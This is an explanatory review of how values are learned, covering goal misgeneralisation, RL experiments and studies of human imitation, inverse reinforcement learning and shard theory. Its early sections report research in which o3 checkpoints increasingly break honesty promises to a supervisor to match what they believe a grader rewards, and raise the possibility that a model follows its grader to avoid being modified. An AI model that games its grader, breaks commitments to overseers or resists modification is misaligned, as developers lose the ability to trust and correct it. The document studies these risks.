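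A change in a model's stated opinions does not necessarily affect its other behaviour. Three standard tests of social bias, including one on decisions about individuals, showed no consistent change as the models' survey answers shifted. The same stance could also arise because the answer resembles the training examples, because the model has learned to agree with the user, or because the model predicts that the answer will score highly.

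### Training objectives and learned goals

A trained model may pursue something that correlated with high scores during training, rather than the objective used to train it.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a well-known example of what they called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it. The reward was correct, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to distinguish reaching the coin from running right. Similarly, someone who sees a person turn left to reach a kettle may not be able to tell whether the person wants the kettle or prefers turning left.

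The scoring process can itself become such a goal. In reinforcement learning for language models, a program or another model often grades the answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, just as the agent ran right without representing the coin.

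Suppose a grader rewards what the developers want on 98 of 100 tasks and makes a mistake on the other two. A model that always does what the developers want will earn the reward on 98 tasks, while one that perfectly predicts what the grader will reward, and does that, will earn it on all 100, so training favours the second. If the grader made no mistakes, both models would earn the reward every time, and training wouldn't favour either one, even with more correctly graded tasks.

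### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To distinguish models that follow their developers from reward-seekers, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. In the first set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership valued honesty. The second set swapped these preferences. A model that follows its developers should be more honest after training on the first set than on the second, and a reward-seeker should show the opposite pattern.

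They put this information into training documents because a model might not believe it in a prompt, or might recognise the prompt as a test. For example, when Højmark and colleagues described the conflict directly, one model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

Researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

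| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both versions of the documents also made the early checkpoint much more honest than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem for the gap because both copies were given documents about honesty.

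Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests involving preferences with no moral content, such as using double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. There was little change when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to documents in general. They separately tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A version trained to cheat for reward shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

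This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks will be rewarded. However, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and the checkpoints were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The method also can't determine why a model follows its grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Both motives would produce similar behaviour while a grader is present.

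The o3 results and the finding that reinforcement learning hardly changed Gemini's safety properties may both be right, although they seem to conflict. Engels and colleagues compared how the models behaved without changing the models' beliefs about who was grading them. A reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developers' aims could get the same results on such tests.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

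*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simple mathematical model of training, offers one explanation for the trend. It proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit such as writing thorough tests may help in some environments and not in others, while working out what the grader rewards can help in nearly all of them. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments gives each specialised habit less practice, while the general strategy keeps getting reinforced. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate if the environments are diverse enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

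If real models behave this way, current training practice could encourage the problem. Lambert reports that developers now train agents in around a million environments, and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than pretraining. The small models that Bhatia, Liu and their colleagues studied had no comparable training.

A toy model can't show how strong this effect is in practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure such effects, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers have tested it on several training set-ups. If a model starts breaking promises more often, these measurements could help engineers find and change the part of the training responsible.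 Adding a penalty for broken promises instead might only teach the model what the grader checks.

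## How people learn values from one another

Someone who watches a flatmate make tea every morning may copy the choice the next day without thinking, may infer that the flatmate likes tea, or may come to like it too. The person would choose tea in each case, so psychologists, like engineers who fit a reward to behaviour, can't tell from that choice alone which of these happened. Psychologists have tried to separate the possibilities by building a learning model of each one and checking which best predicts people's choices.

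### Three things an observed choice can change

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared three accounts. In decision biasing, seeing a choice makes the watcher more likely to do the same on their next turn but has no effect on what they value. In model-based imitation, the watcher infers the other person's values, stores them separately from their own, and lets them influence later choices. In value shaping, the watcher's own value for an act rises whenever someone else does it, as if the watcher had received a reward. If $Q(d)$ is the value the watcher puts on the demonstrated act $d$, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate, each demonstration changes it as follows:

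$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha\,\big[1 - Q(d)\big]$$

With a rate of 0.2, each demonstration closes a fifth of the gap between an option's value and 1. If tea starts at 0, its value is 0.20 after one demonstration, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. A watcher with a Boltzmann parameter of 3, who still values coffee at 0, will then choose tea 81% of the time until their own experience changes the values. Under the standard form of decision biasing with the same rate, a watcher who would otherwise choose at even odds will pick tea 60% of the time on the next turn, however many demonstrations they have seen. After that turn, they will return to 50%.

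| Account | What the demonstration changes | Closest machine learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | The next choice only | A step of behavioural cloning that lasts for one choice |
| Model-based imitation | A separate estimate of the other person's values | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Value shaping | The watcher's own values | Reinforcement learning with a bonus for matching the demonstrator |

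GAIL also rewards a learner for resembling the demonstrator, though it has to learn what counts as a resemblance. (Despite the name, value shaping isn't potential shaping, because it can change which choice looks best.)

In the version of value shaping that best fitted people's behaviour, the value of the option the demonstrator passed over also moves towards −1 at the same rate. If the flatmate makes tea on 70% of mornings, the watcher's values average about 0.4 for tea and −0.4 for coffee. At those values, the same watcher chooses tea 92% of the time. Cloning would reproduce the 70%, whereas a person who learns by value shaping may end up with a stronger preference than the one they saw.

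### Watching another player

Najar and colleagues tested the accounts with a simple game. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which won or lost them a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment, which had 24 participants, and 60% in the second, which had 44. Between their own turns, participants saw which symbol another player picked from the same pair, but not whether it won. They believed the other player was the person who had arrived with them, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled player picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled player 20%. Everyone in the first experiment saw both kinds of player, while each person in the second saw only one.

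When the player was skilled, value shaping was the best model of the choices of an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and all participants in the second. Najar and colleagues then analysed data from 302 people in an earlier study, in which the chances of winning drifted over time and the demonstrations were recordings of real players. Value shaping was again the best model, with an estimated share of 53% of participants, compared with 25% if the four models had done equally well.

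The fourth model included no influence from other players, and it fitted best when the player being watched was unskilled. Even so, in the second experiment, people who could watch an unskilled player made the better choice four percentage points less often than when they learned alone, while people who could watch a skilled player made it five points more often. A player who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, if the watcher knows to do the opposite. When the imitation rate in the models could be negative, value shaping fitted the unskilled group in the second experiment best too, so some people may have learned to avoid what the unskilled player chose.

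Participants had to judge a demonstrator's skill without seeing the demonstrator's winnings. Najar and colleagues propose that people trust a demonstrator more each time the demonstrator picks what they already believe is best. Adding this rule improved their model's fit in both experiments. The rule takes very little thought to apply, but someone who prefers the wrong symbol will come to trust demonstrators who make the same mistake. In the sample of 302, the better demonstrator was right 84% of the time and the worse one 60%. Participants imitated the better one more only if the researchers had told them the demonstrators' scores on a reasoning test.

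In all three samples, people also gave more weight to their own results than to other players' choices. For example, if the rate for personal experience is 0.4 and three demonstrations have raised a symbol's value to 0.49, a single loss lowers it to −0.11. Cloning doesn't make this distinction or adjust for skill, because the log loss counts every demonstration equally unless an engineer gives some more weight.

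The experiments are strong evidence against decision biasing. Under decision biasing, a demonstration's influence should fade after one choice, but people were still following it two choices later, and the models of decision biasing couldn't reproduce this. The evidence for a change in value is weaker. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that in a game of single choices, valuing a symbol more has the same effect as a lasting tendency to choose it, and such a tendency would be an ordinary form of cloning. A task with several steps could distinguish the two, just as moving the kettle would distinguish a taste for tea from a habit of turning left. Participants also had to repeat the other player's choice before the game continued, so part of the effect may come from having made the choice themselves.

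### When copying gives the wrong answer

A tea drinker watches a flatmate who hates tea reach for the left of two tins. If the tea drinker copied the flatmate, they would get coffee. To get tea, the tea drinker has to infer that the left tin probably contains coffee and reach for the other one.

Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, gave 43 people a problem of this kind. Participants first learned the food preferences of two other people, one with tastes similar to their own and one with different tastes. They then watched each person play slot machines that dispensed food, but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials they played the machines themselves, knowing they would have to eat the food from one of their choices.

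Participants picked their own best machine about equally often whichever person they had watched. Collette and colleagues compared a model that inferred what each machine contained with one that learned to copy. To make the comparison fair, they let the copying model reverse its preferences when the other person's tastes differed from the participant's. The inference model still described almost every participant better. The biggest difference was over the middle-ranked machine, which some people chose much more often than others.

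Participants did this while a scanner measured activity across their brains. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose with the value of a choice to the person making it, even when the participant disliked the food. No region tracked the choice's value to the participant. This is good evidence that people can represent someone else's values without adopting them.

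Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had described this sort of reasoning in 2009 as inverse planning. A watcher assumes that other people act more or less sensibly to get what they want, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen with a kettle on the left and a fridge on the right, and is equally likely to want tea or juice. A person who wants tea steps left 90% of the time, and one who wants juice does so 20% of the time, perhaps to get a glass. After one step left, the chance that they want tea is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After a second step left with the same odds, it is 95%. Baker and colleagues showed people animations of figures moving through simple mazes and asked what each figure's goal was. Models that infer goals in this way predicted the answers well,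 especially when they allowed the figure to change goals along the way. These models perform Bayesian IRL and assume noisily rational behaviour, so people seem to make some of the same assumptions as the algorithms.

People don't always go to this trouble. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, studied how they switch between copying someone's actions and inferring the goal, which psychologists call emulation. Each slot machine in their task gave out green, red and blue tokens, and participants could see the odds. Only one colour was worth money at any time. The person they watched knew which colour it was, and the participants didn't. Suppose the machines have these odds:

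| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The other player has been choosing A for some time, but picks C when given a choice between A and C. Only blue is more likely from C than from A, so blue must now be the valuable colour. The watcher must then choose between A and B. Copying the player's most frequent choice leads to A, while emulation leads to B, which gives four times as many blue tokens as A.

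Charpentier and colleagues ran the study with 30 people, then published their analysis plan and repeated the study with another 30. In the first group, a model that always emulated predicted 68% of choices by people it hadn't been fitted to, and a model that always copied predicted 71%. A model that shifted between the two strategies according to which was more reliable predicted 77%. In the second group, the figures were 68%, 72% and 75%. People relied more on emulation when the valuable colour changed often, which made old choices a poor guide, and when the odds on the machines were easy to tell apart. The shift was moderate, with the model's estimated weight on emulation at 0.60 under the conditions that most favoured it and 0.47 under those that least favoured it.

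These results look inconsistent with Najar and colleagues', but the tasks gave people different information.

| Study | What watchers knew | What they had to work out | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najar and colleagues | Each symbol is worth the same to both players | Which symbol wins more often | Value shaping |
| Collette and colleagues | Which foods the other person likes | Which foods each machine gives | Inference |
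| Charpentier and colleagues | Which tokens each machine gives | Which token is valuable | A mixture of copying and inference |

In Najar and colleagues' game, a good choice for the other player was always a good choice for the watcher, so watchers had little to gain from modelling the player separately. They could also learn from their own winnings. Collette and colleagues' participants had no winnings to learn from, and copying would often have led them to eat the wrong food. Each task therefore favoured the strategy that won in it. Najar and colleagues similarly suggest that people model someone else only when they need to.

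The form of copying also varied. In Charpentier and colleagues' study, an exploratory model that based its copying only on the most recent choice did at least as well as one that built up a record over many choices. Copying based on the latest choice is closer to decision biasing than to value shaping, and it makes sense in a game where the valuable colour keeps changing and a long memory would be misleading. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, concludes that social learning consists of several complementary strategies, a view that fits this evidence better than any single account.

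### Wanting what other people want

None of these tasks shows that people take on another person's goals. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) distinguishes learning that something is a means to an end from coming to want it as an end. Najar and colleagues' participants already wanted points before the game began. When another player picked a symbol, participants may have concluded that it was more likely to win, without coming to care about the symbol itself. In IRL terms, their beliefs about the environment would have changed while their reward function stayed the same.

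One could test this by telling people that the symbols no longer pay anything and seeing whether they still prefer the ones that others chose. In a similar experiment, researchers taught rats that a signal came before food, then made the food unpleasant. The rats would still press a lever for the signal alone.

Rigoli proposes that people sometimes adopt the goals they see others pursue, and calls this imitative incentive learning. Designers of assistance games want to avoid this in a robot, which shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself because it sees that a person wants some. Among people, though, it may be useful, since shared goals can make it easier for a group to cooperate.

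The best evidence Rigoli finds comes from young children. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), in *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, worked with six children aged three to five. At first, the children worked for food but not for a small plastic disc (or, for one child, a piece of string). Each child then did a task beside a peer who received discs. A partition hid what the peer was doing, and the child in the study got no discs however well they did. This continued until the child kept asking for discs or tried to take them. Afterwards, all six children worked for discs, and discs also helped them learn new tasks.

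The children had never been able to exchange the discs for anything, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves. This is plausible, but the children may have thought that discs would be useful later, or that getting one showed the adult was pleased. They also saw other children receive discs, which isn't quite the same as seeing them pursue discs. Being refused something might also make it attractive, a possibility that *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* tested with three preschoolers. Putting strings and toothpicks out of bounds in front of an empty chair didn't make them attractive, but doing so with another child in the chair did. The samples are tiny, but the presence of another child seems to matter.

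Evidence from adults is harder to interpret. In a study by Garvert and colleagues, which Rigoli discusses, people chose between receiving a small sum of money soon or a larger sum later. They then made the same choices for someone else, with feedback on what that person preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's. The participants may have adopted those preferences, or the feedback may have rewarded them for making that kind of choice.

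Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, extend the idea to whole societies. They argue that people acquire values both by imitating others and by experiencing what brings rewards and punishments. A medieval French serf might come to value obedience because the local lord punished disobedience, and also because other serfs obeyed. If the lord then lost his power, serfs would start to learn from experience that disobedience was no longer punished, while still learning obedience from one another. On this account, imitation slows changes in values and keeps a group cooperating while they happen.

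People also choose whom to imitate. According to the research Rigoli and Lennon review, people prefer to imitate those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and children prefer those who seem to be trying to teach. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that medieval serfs copied other serfs more than they copied nobles, because nobles seemed too different from them. The theory is consistent with what psychologists know about imitation, but the medieval example illustrates the theory rather than testing it.

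### Praise as a message

People also teach values deliberately, often with praise and punishment. Suppose a parent praises a child for putting toys back in their box and mildly scolds the child for tipping them out. If the praise is worth 1 to the child and the scolding −0.5, the child can gain 0.5 again and again by tipping the toys out and putting them back. Few parents would expect this, because they assume the child will understand the praise as a message about what to do.

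Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared two models of teaching, one in which the teacher expects the learner to collect as much reward as possible and one in which the teacher expects the learner to treat feedback as a comment on its action. Participants trained a virtual animal, responding to isolated actions in one experiment and giving feedback while it learned in the other. Both experiments supported the second model. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

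An algorithm that adds up human feedback as if it were reward can therefore get stuck in a loop, like the delivery robot that paced back and forth. Treating feedback as a comment on the action avoids the loop, because praise for tidying then means only that tidying was right at that moment. But *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* points out that a reaction to one action doesn't identify the best one, so the learner still has to try alternatives.

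People also seem to expect punishment to work as a message. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at a person with punishments directed at an action. When the recipient had mistaken one kind for the other, people predicted the recipient's future behaviour from the kind of punishment the recipient believed it was, not the kind it actually was.

These studies examine what teachers and onlookers expect but don't establish how children learn. A child could understand exactly what a parent wants and still tidy up only when the parent is watching.

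### An agent that learned to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to get machines to learn a group's values from its behaviour, as they say a child does. They recruited 300 people in the US, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen. The onions were closer to the stove in the left half than in the right, but the left-hand player could help the other by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves. Helping took time away from making their own soup. The participants didn't know that the other cook was a computer program.

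In the first round, with participants on the easier side, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White players shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a great deal. It is also unclear how much of the difference was cultural. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning appeared to influence how people played.

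They then used maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network as the reward function, to infer a reward from each group's first-round play. The network received 18 numbers describing the game, such as the cook's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. These figures are easy to read, unlike the weights of a large language model. But Oliveira and colleagues report a single reward for each group, so it is hard to know how much the figures would change with a different sample.

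Cloning could have reproduced each group's average behaviour in the original kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues wanted to know whether the rewards would carry over to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the Latino reward still rated sharing more highly relative to cooking than the White reward did. They also tried the rewards in a different task, in which an agent with a fairly good income could keep its money or donate one unit at a time to a poorer agent. Both agents had expenses at every step. The first agent received the following reward:

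$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{I have money}] + w\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the other has money}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{I have none}]$$

Each bracketed term is 1 when its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is 0.27 or 0.08. The agent with the Latino reward donated more often.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one unit of money keeps either agent going for one more step. If the first agent runs out, it is 2 worse off for that step, since it loses a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1. It gets a reward of $w$ for keeping the other agent going. Donating the unit is therefore worthwhile if the first agent's chance of needing it is below $w/2$, which is 13.5% for the Latino reward and 4% for the White one. Agents with either reward should donate mainly when they have plenty and the other agent has nothing, which is how they behaved.

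The transfer depended on a person deciding what the two tasks had in common. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the features by hand. They paired "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", and carried over only these two features. The network also had a feature for whether the agent itself was holding an onion, which seems at least as close to having a resource as an onion in a pot. Once someone has made the match, a larger $w$ will naturally lead to more donations. The experiment shows that a learned reward can be reused in a new task if its features still apply, but the agent didn't discover that giving away money is like giving away onions.

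The players' own behaviour also raises doubts about treating sharing as a fixed reward. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, where the other cook helped a random half of them. When participants returned to the easier side, only those who had received help shared significantly more than before, so playing on the harder side was not enough to make people more generous. Those who got help may have come to value helping, felt they owed something in return, or learned from the other cook that sharing was normal in this game. A reward inferred from the first round alone would miss this change.

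Nobody has yet checked whether the two groups of people would differ in the donation task as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this as a next step, but caution that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard economic trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If the description of a game can change how generously people play it, a reward learned from what people do with onions may be a poor guide to what they would do with money.

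## Inborn drives and learned values in people and in AI agents

The children who learned to work for plastic discs already wanted food, and probably an adult's attention. Rigoli attributes part of what people find rewarding to this kind of learning. But such learning builds new wants on old ones, so a newborn must find some things rewarding from the start. People begin by wanting milk and warmth and grow up to care about friends, honesty or the survival of tigers. AI researchers study how this happens because it is the only process known to have produced human values.

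### Cost functions in the brain

*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposes that the brain learns by optimising cost functions, much as artificial neural networks do. It suggests that these functions differ between brain areas and change as a child develops. Genes shape the cost functions, and specifying one that leads to a skill may take far fewer biological resources than specifying the skill itself.

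In ordinary supervised learning, an engineer supplies the right answers, but a brain has to generate its own error signals. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that an area for recognising faces might start with a crude inborn test, such as two dots above a line. Once it can find faces, signals from areas that process social reward could train it to tell expressions apart. Similarly, a duckling memorises what its parent looks like, then uses that memory to set targets that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. In both cases an early cost function helps build a later one, so what the brain optimises is partly learned.

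People tend to move in ways that save energy and limit the risk of injury, which is some evidence of optimisation. But as Marblestone and colleagues point out, one can describe many processes as optimising something, including the laws of physics. They propose a stronger hypothesis to test, that the brain can work out which connections contributed to a result and can control which cost function each network learns from.

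Evolution could have tuned the inborn rewards. Sotala describes simulations by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing but explore in the first half of their lives and could increase their evolutionary fitness only in the second. The best reward function made the agents enjoy practising simple skills in "childhood", before those skills were useful. This result could explain why children enjoy play for its own sake. It also means that a crude-looking inborn reward can be well suited to what the learner will need later.

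### Sympathy and approval

Inborn rewards for food and warmth don't obviously lead to kindness. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) proposes that people also have inborn social rewards, and describes four that could come from a single mechanism.

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about how the other person feels | Sympathy: their pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad | Schadenfreude: their distress feels good |
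| When the other person is thinking about you | Approval: it feels good if they think well of you | Provocation: it feels good to annoy them |

A powerful AI whose only social drive was sympathy could be dangerous. If it cared only about how much pleasure people felt, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. According to Byrnes, the approval drive counteracts this in people by leading them to follow norms, respect what others want and take pride in being a certain kind of person. People can feel this pride even when nobody is there to express approval. Some care, for example, how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them.

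Byrnes describes two ways in which someone could become proud of knowing about wine. Their friends might admire wine experts, so that talking about wine earns approval. Or they might love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. The first way resembles value shaping, except that the reward comes from the friends' approval and not from seeing what the friends choose. Byrnes offers this as a sketch of how the brain might work, and the details of the second way are still unclear.

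### What a reward leaves behind

The distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning helps to explain how crude rewards could lead to complex values. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese. In temporal-difference learning, the value $V(s)$ of the sound changes by

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V(s')$ is the value of what comes next. If the cheese has a reward of 1 and everything starts with a value of 0, the sound's value rises to 1. Now suppose a light comes on before the sound. No cheese arrives between the light and the sound, so $r$ is 0, but the sound has a value of 1, so the light's value rises to 1 too. The mouse has come to value a light that has never itself been a reward. Activity in the brain's dopamine system follows the error $\delta$ fairly closely, which suggests that brains do something similar.

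Sotala builds a definition of human values on this distinction. People form concepts that group together situations in which they were rewarded, and these concepts acquire a positive or negative feeling. The feeling can spread, so someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo and later become anxious about any conversation that could lead to an invitation. The feeling also depends on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they want it even before tasting it in that state.

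Some of these values stay attractive after the original reward has gone, and Sotala calls these intrinsic. Under the simple learning rule, $\delta$ is −1 when the cheese stops coming and the sound's value falls back to 0, so something else must preserve intrinsic values. Sotala bases the definition on what people like rather than what they want, because people can want things compulsively without enjoying them. Sotala calls this choice a conjecture. The theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher aims.

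Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, treats values as influences that affect decisions in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a "shard" that favours friendship when a friend is around. Because the person was thinking about the friend rather than a reward signal, they come to value the friend.

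Shard theory therefore predicts that learning from reward needn't produce someone who wants reward above all else. Few people would accept a device that stimulated their reward system forever if it meant never seeing their friends again. The same prediction can apply to an agent that makes plans. *Reward Function Design* explains that an agent with a learned value function generally uses that function, rather than the true reward, to judge complex plans, so it can reject a plan that would be highly rewarding.

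ErisApprentice (2024) finds in *Shard Theory* that the theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences. A person can read one article about factory farming and immediately stop enjoying bacon in every context, without any new experience of eating it. A theory in which each reward strengthens a few local habits has trouble explaining that change.

### Why Miriam had a flu jab

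If people value many things only because of what they lead to, a learner that reads each choice as a sign of reward will miss the reason for it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. An IRL algorithm might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding for her. In fact, she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

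$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself. The second term adds up the difference that $o$ makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to other outcomes they care about:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) ={}& \big[V(x)P(x\mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]\\ &- \big[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

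Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she believes the jab cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The jab's impact is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. If the needle hurts a little, so that $r$ is −0.5, the jab's total value is 1. A learner that treats this total as a reward will infer that she enjoys being vaccinated. If she then becomes immune to flu, the jab is worth −0.5 to her, but the learner will still book one. And if someone invents a painless pill that cuts the risk to 2%, the learner can't work out that it is worth 1.8 to her.

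IRL can represent the right answer if its world model includes flu and how vaccines affect it. But a reward for being vaccinated also fits the same choice, just as a reward for turning left fits the walk to the kettle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, warn that both learned and hand-written rewards often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them.

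### Inferring values from other values

Miriam's pill is a small example of what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. People care about far more outcomes than they can show in their behaviour, including some that have never happened. A music service can predict what someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but nobody has data on how people react to an unprecedented catastrophe.

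People do this easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and nearly everyone values health. The proposal is to give machines the same ability. Inverse planning models already infer goals from actions, and could also infer one value from another by assuming that the first serves the second. A machine that saw Miriam get her jab could infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would want the pill.

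The method works less well for things that people value for no further reason. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can't give any reason for hating pain. Suppose Miriam also sings in a choir. She might go to choir to see friends or meet clients, and a learner that knows her other values could work out how much those reasons matter to her. If she loves singing for its own sake, the value she places on it belongs in $r(o)$, and her other values needn't imply it. The learner would then need other evidence, such as whether she still goes after her friends have left.

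How much the proposal helps therefore depends on how many ends people have. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values seem hopelessly complex only because researchers ignore their structure. Values do have structure, but the formula lets any outcome have its own $r$, so the fact that people have many instrumental values doesn't show that they have only a few ultimate ones. A learner also needs to know how people weigh their ends against each other. If it knows only that Miriam values music and a long life, it can't predict whether she would take a drug that added ten years to her life but dulled her hearing.

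False beliefs cause a further difficulty. Someone may value smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless. The formula correctly describes what this person values now, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke.

It is also unclear where people's ends come from. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) rejects two common answers. The first is that the only real ends are inborn signals, such as those for food and sex. Love and science would then be mere means of triggering those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them directly. The second is that people's ends are goals they have acquired, such as proving a theorem. But if acquiring a goal is a kind of learning, that learning already needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide.

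De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. People can discount a misleading signal, as they do with an optical illusion, and can revise a value by reasoning. Someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less without tasting it again. Shard theory leaves out this kind of top-down change. On de Font-Reaulx's account, people use their own rewards as evidence of value, roughly as the robot in an assistance game uses a person's behaviour.

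The theory explains how people can correct their values, but it defines basic value only by its role in the mind, so it leaves open which ends people have. Learning can also fail if the signal is consistently wrong. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, more experience won't lead to the right values.

### From people to machines

Shard theory, as AXRP's 2023 interview with Pope introduces it, focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. That suggests an argument about AI:

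1. People's inborn rewards are crude. They respond to things like sugar, pain and smiles, and don't specify values such as honesty.
2. Many people nevertheless acquire values that others can live with.
3. They do so largely by learning from those rewards.
4. AI agents can learn from rewards in a similar way.
5. AI agents could therefore acquire workable values from rewards that don't specify those values exactly.

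The argument shows at most that this is possible. Byrnes similarly argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

The first premise is true only in a limited sense. The rewards may be simple, but evolution had a very long time to select ones that work well with human brains and childhoods. A reward for passing a programming test has no such history. Engineers can, however, choose rewards deliberately. Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation, and would decide whose approval the AI wants, whereas parents can't decide whose approval their teenagers want. But no one knows how to write even the sympathy reward as a program, since the program would have to detect what a person is feeling. One idea is to train an AI on many videos, then find and label the concepts of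 emotion it has formed.

An AI might also apply sympathy to the wrong things. People seem to have inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch that help determine whom they care about, but they still disagree about whether flies deserve sympathy. An AI with different detectors could end up caring about teddy bears or being indifferent to people.

The second premise is true of many people but not all, and the same inborn drives also produce cruelty and status-seeking. A powerful AI would need better values than a typical person, or at least more reliable ones.

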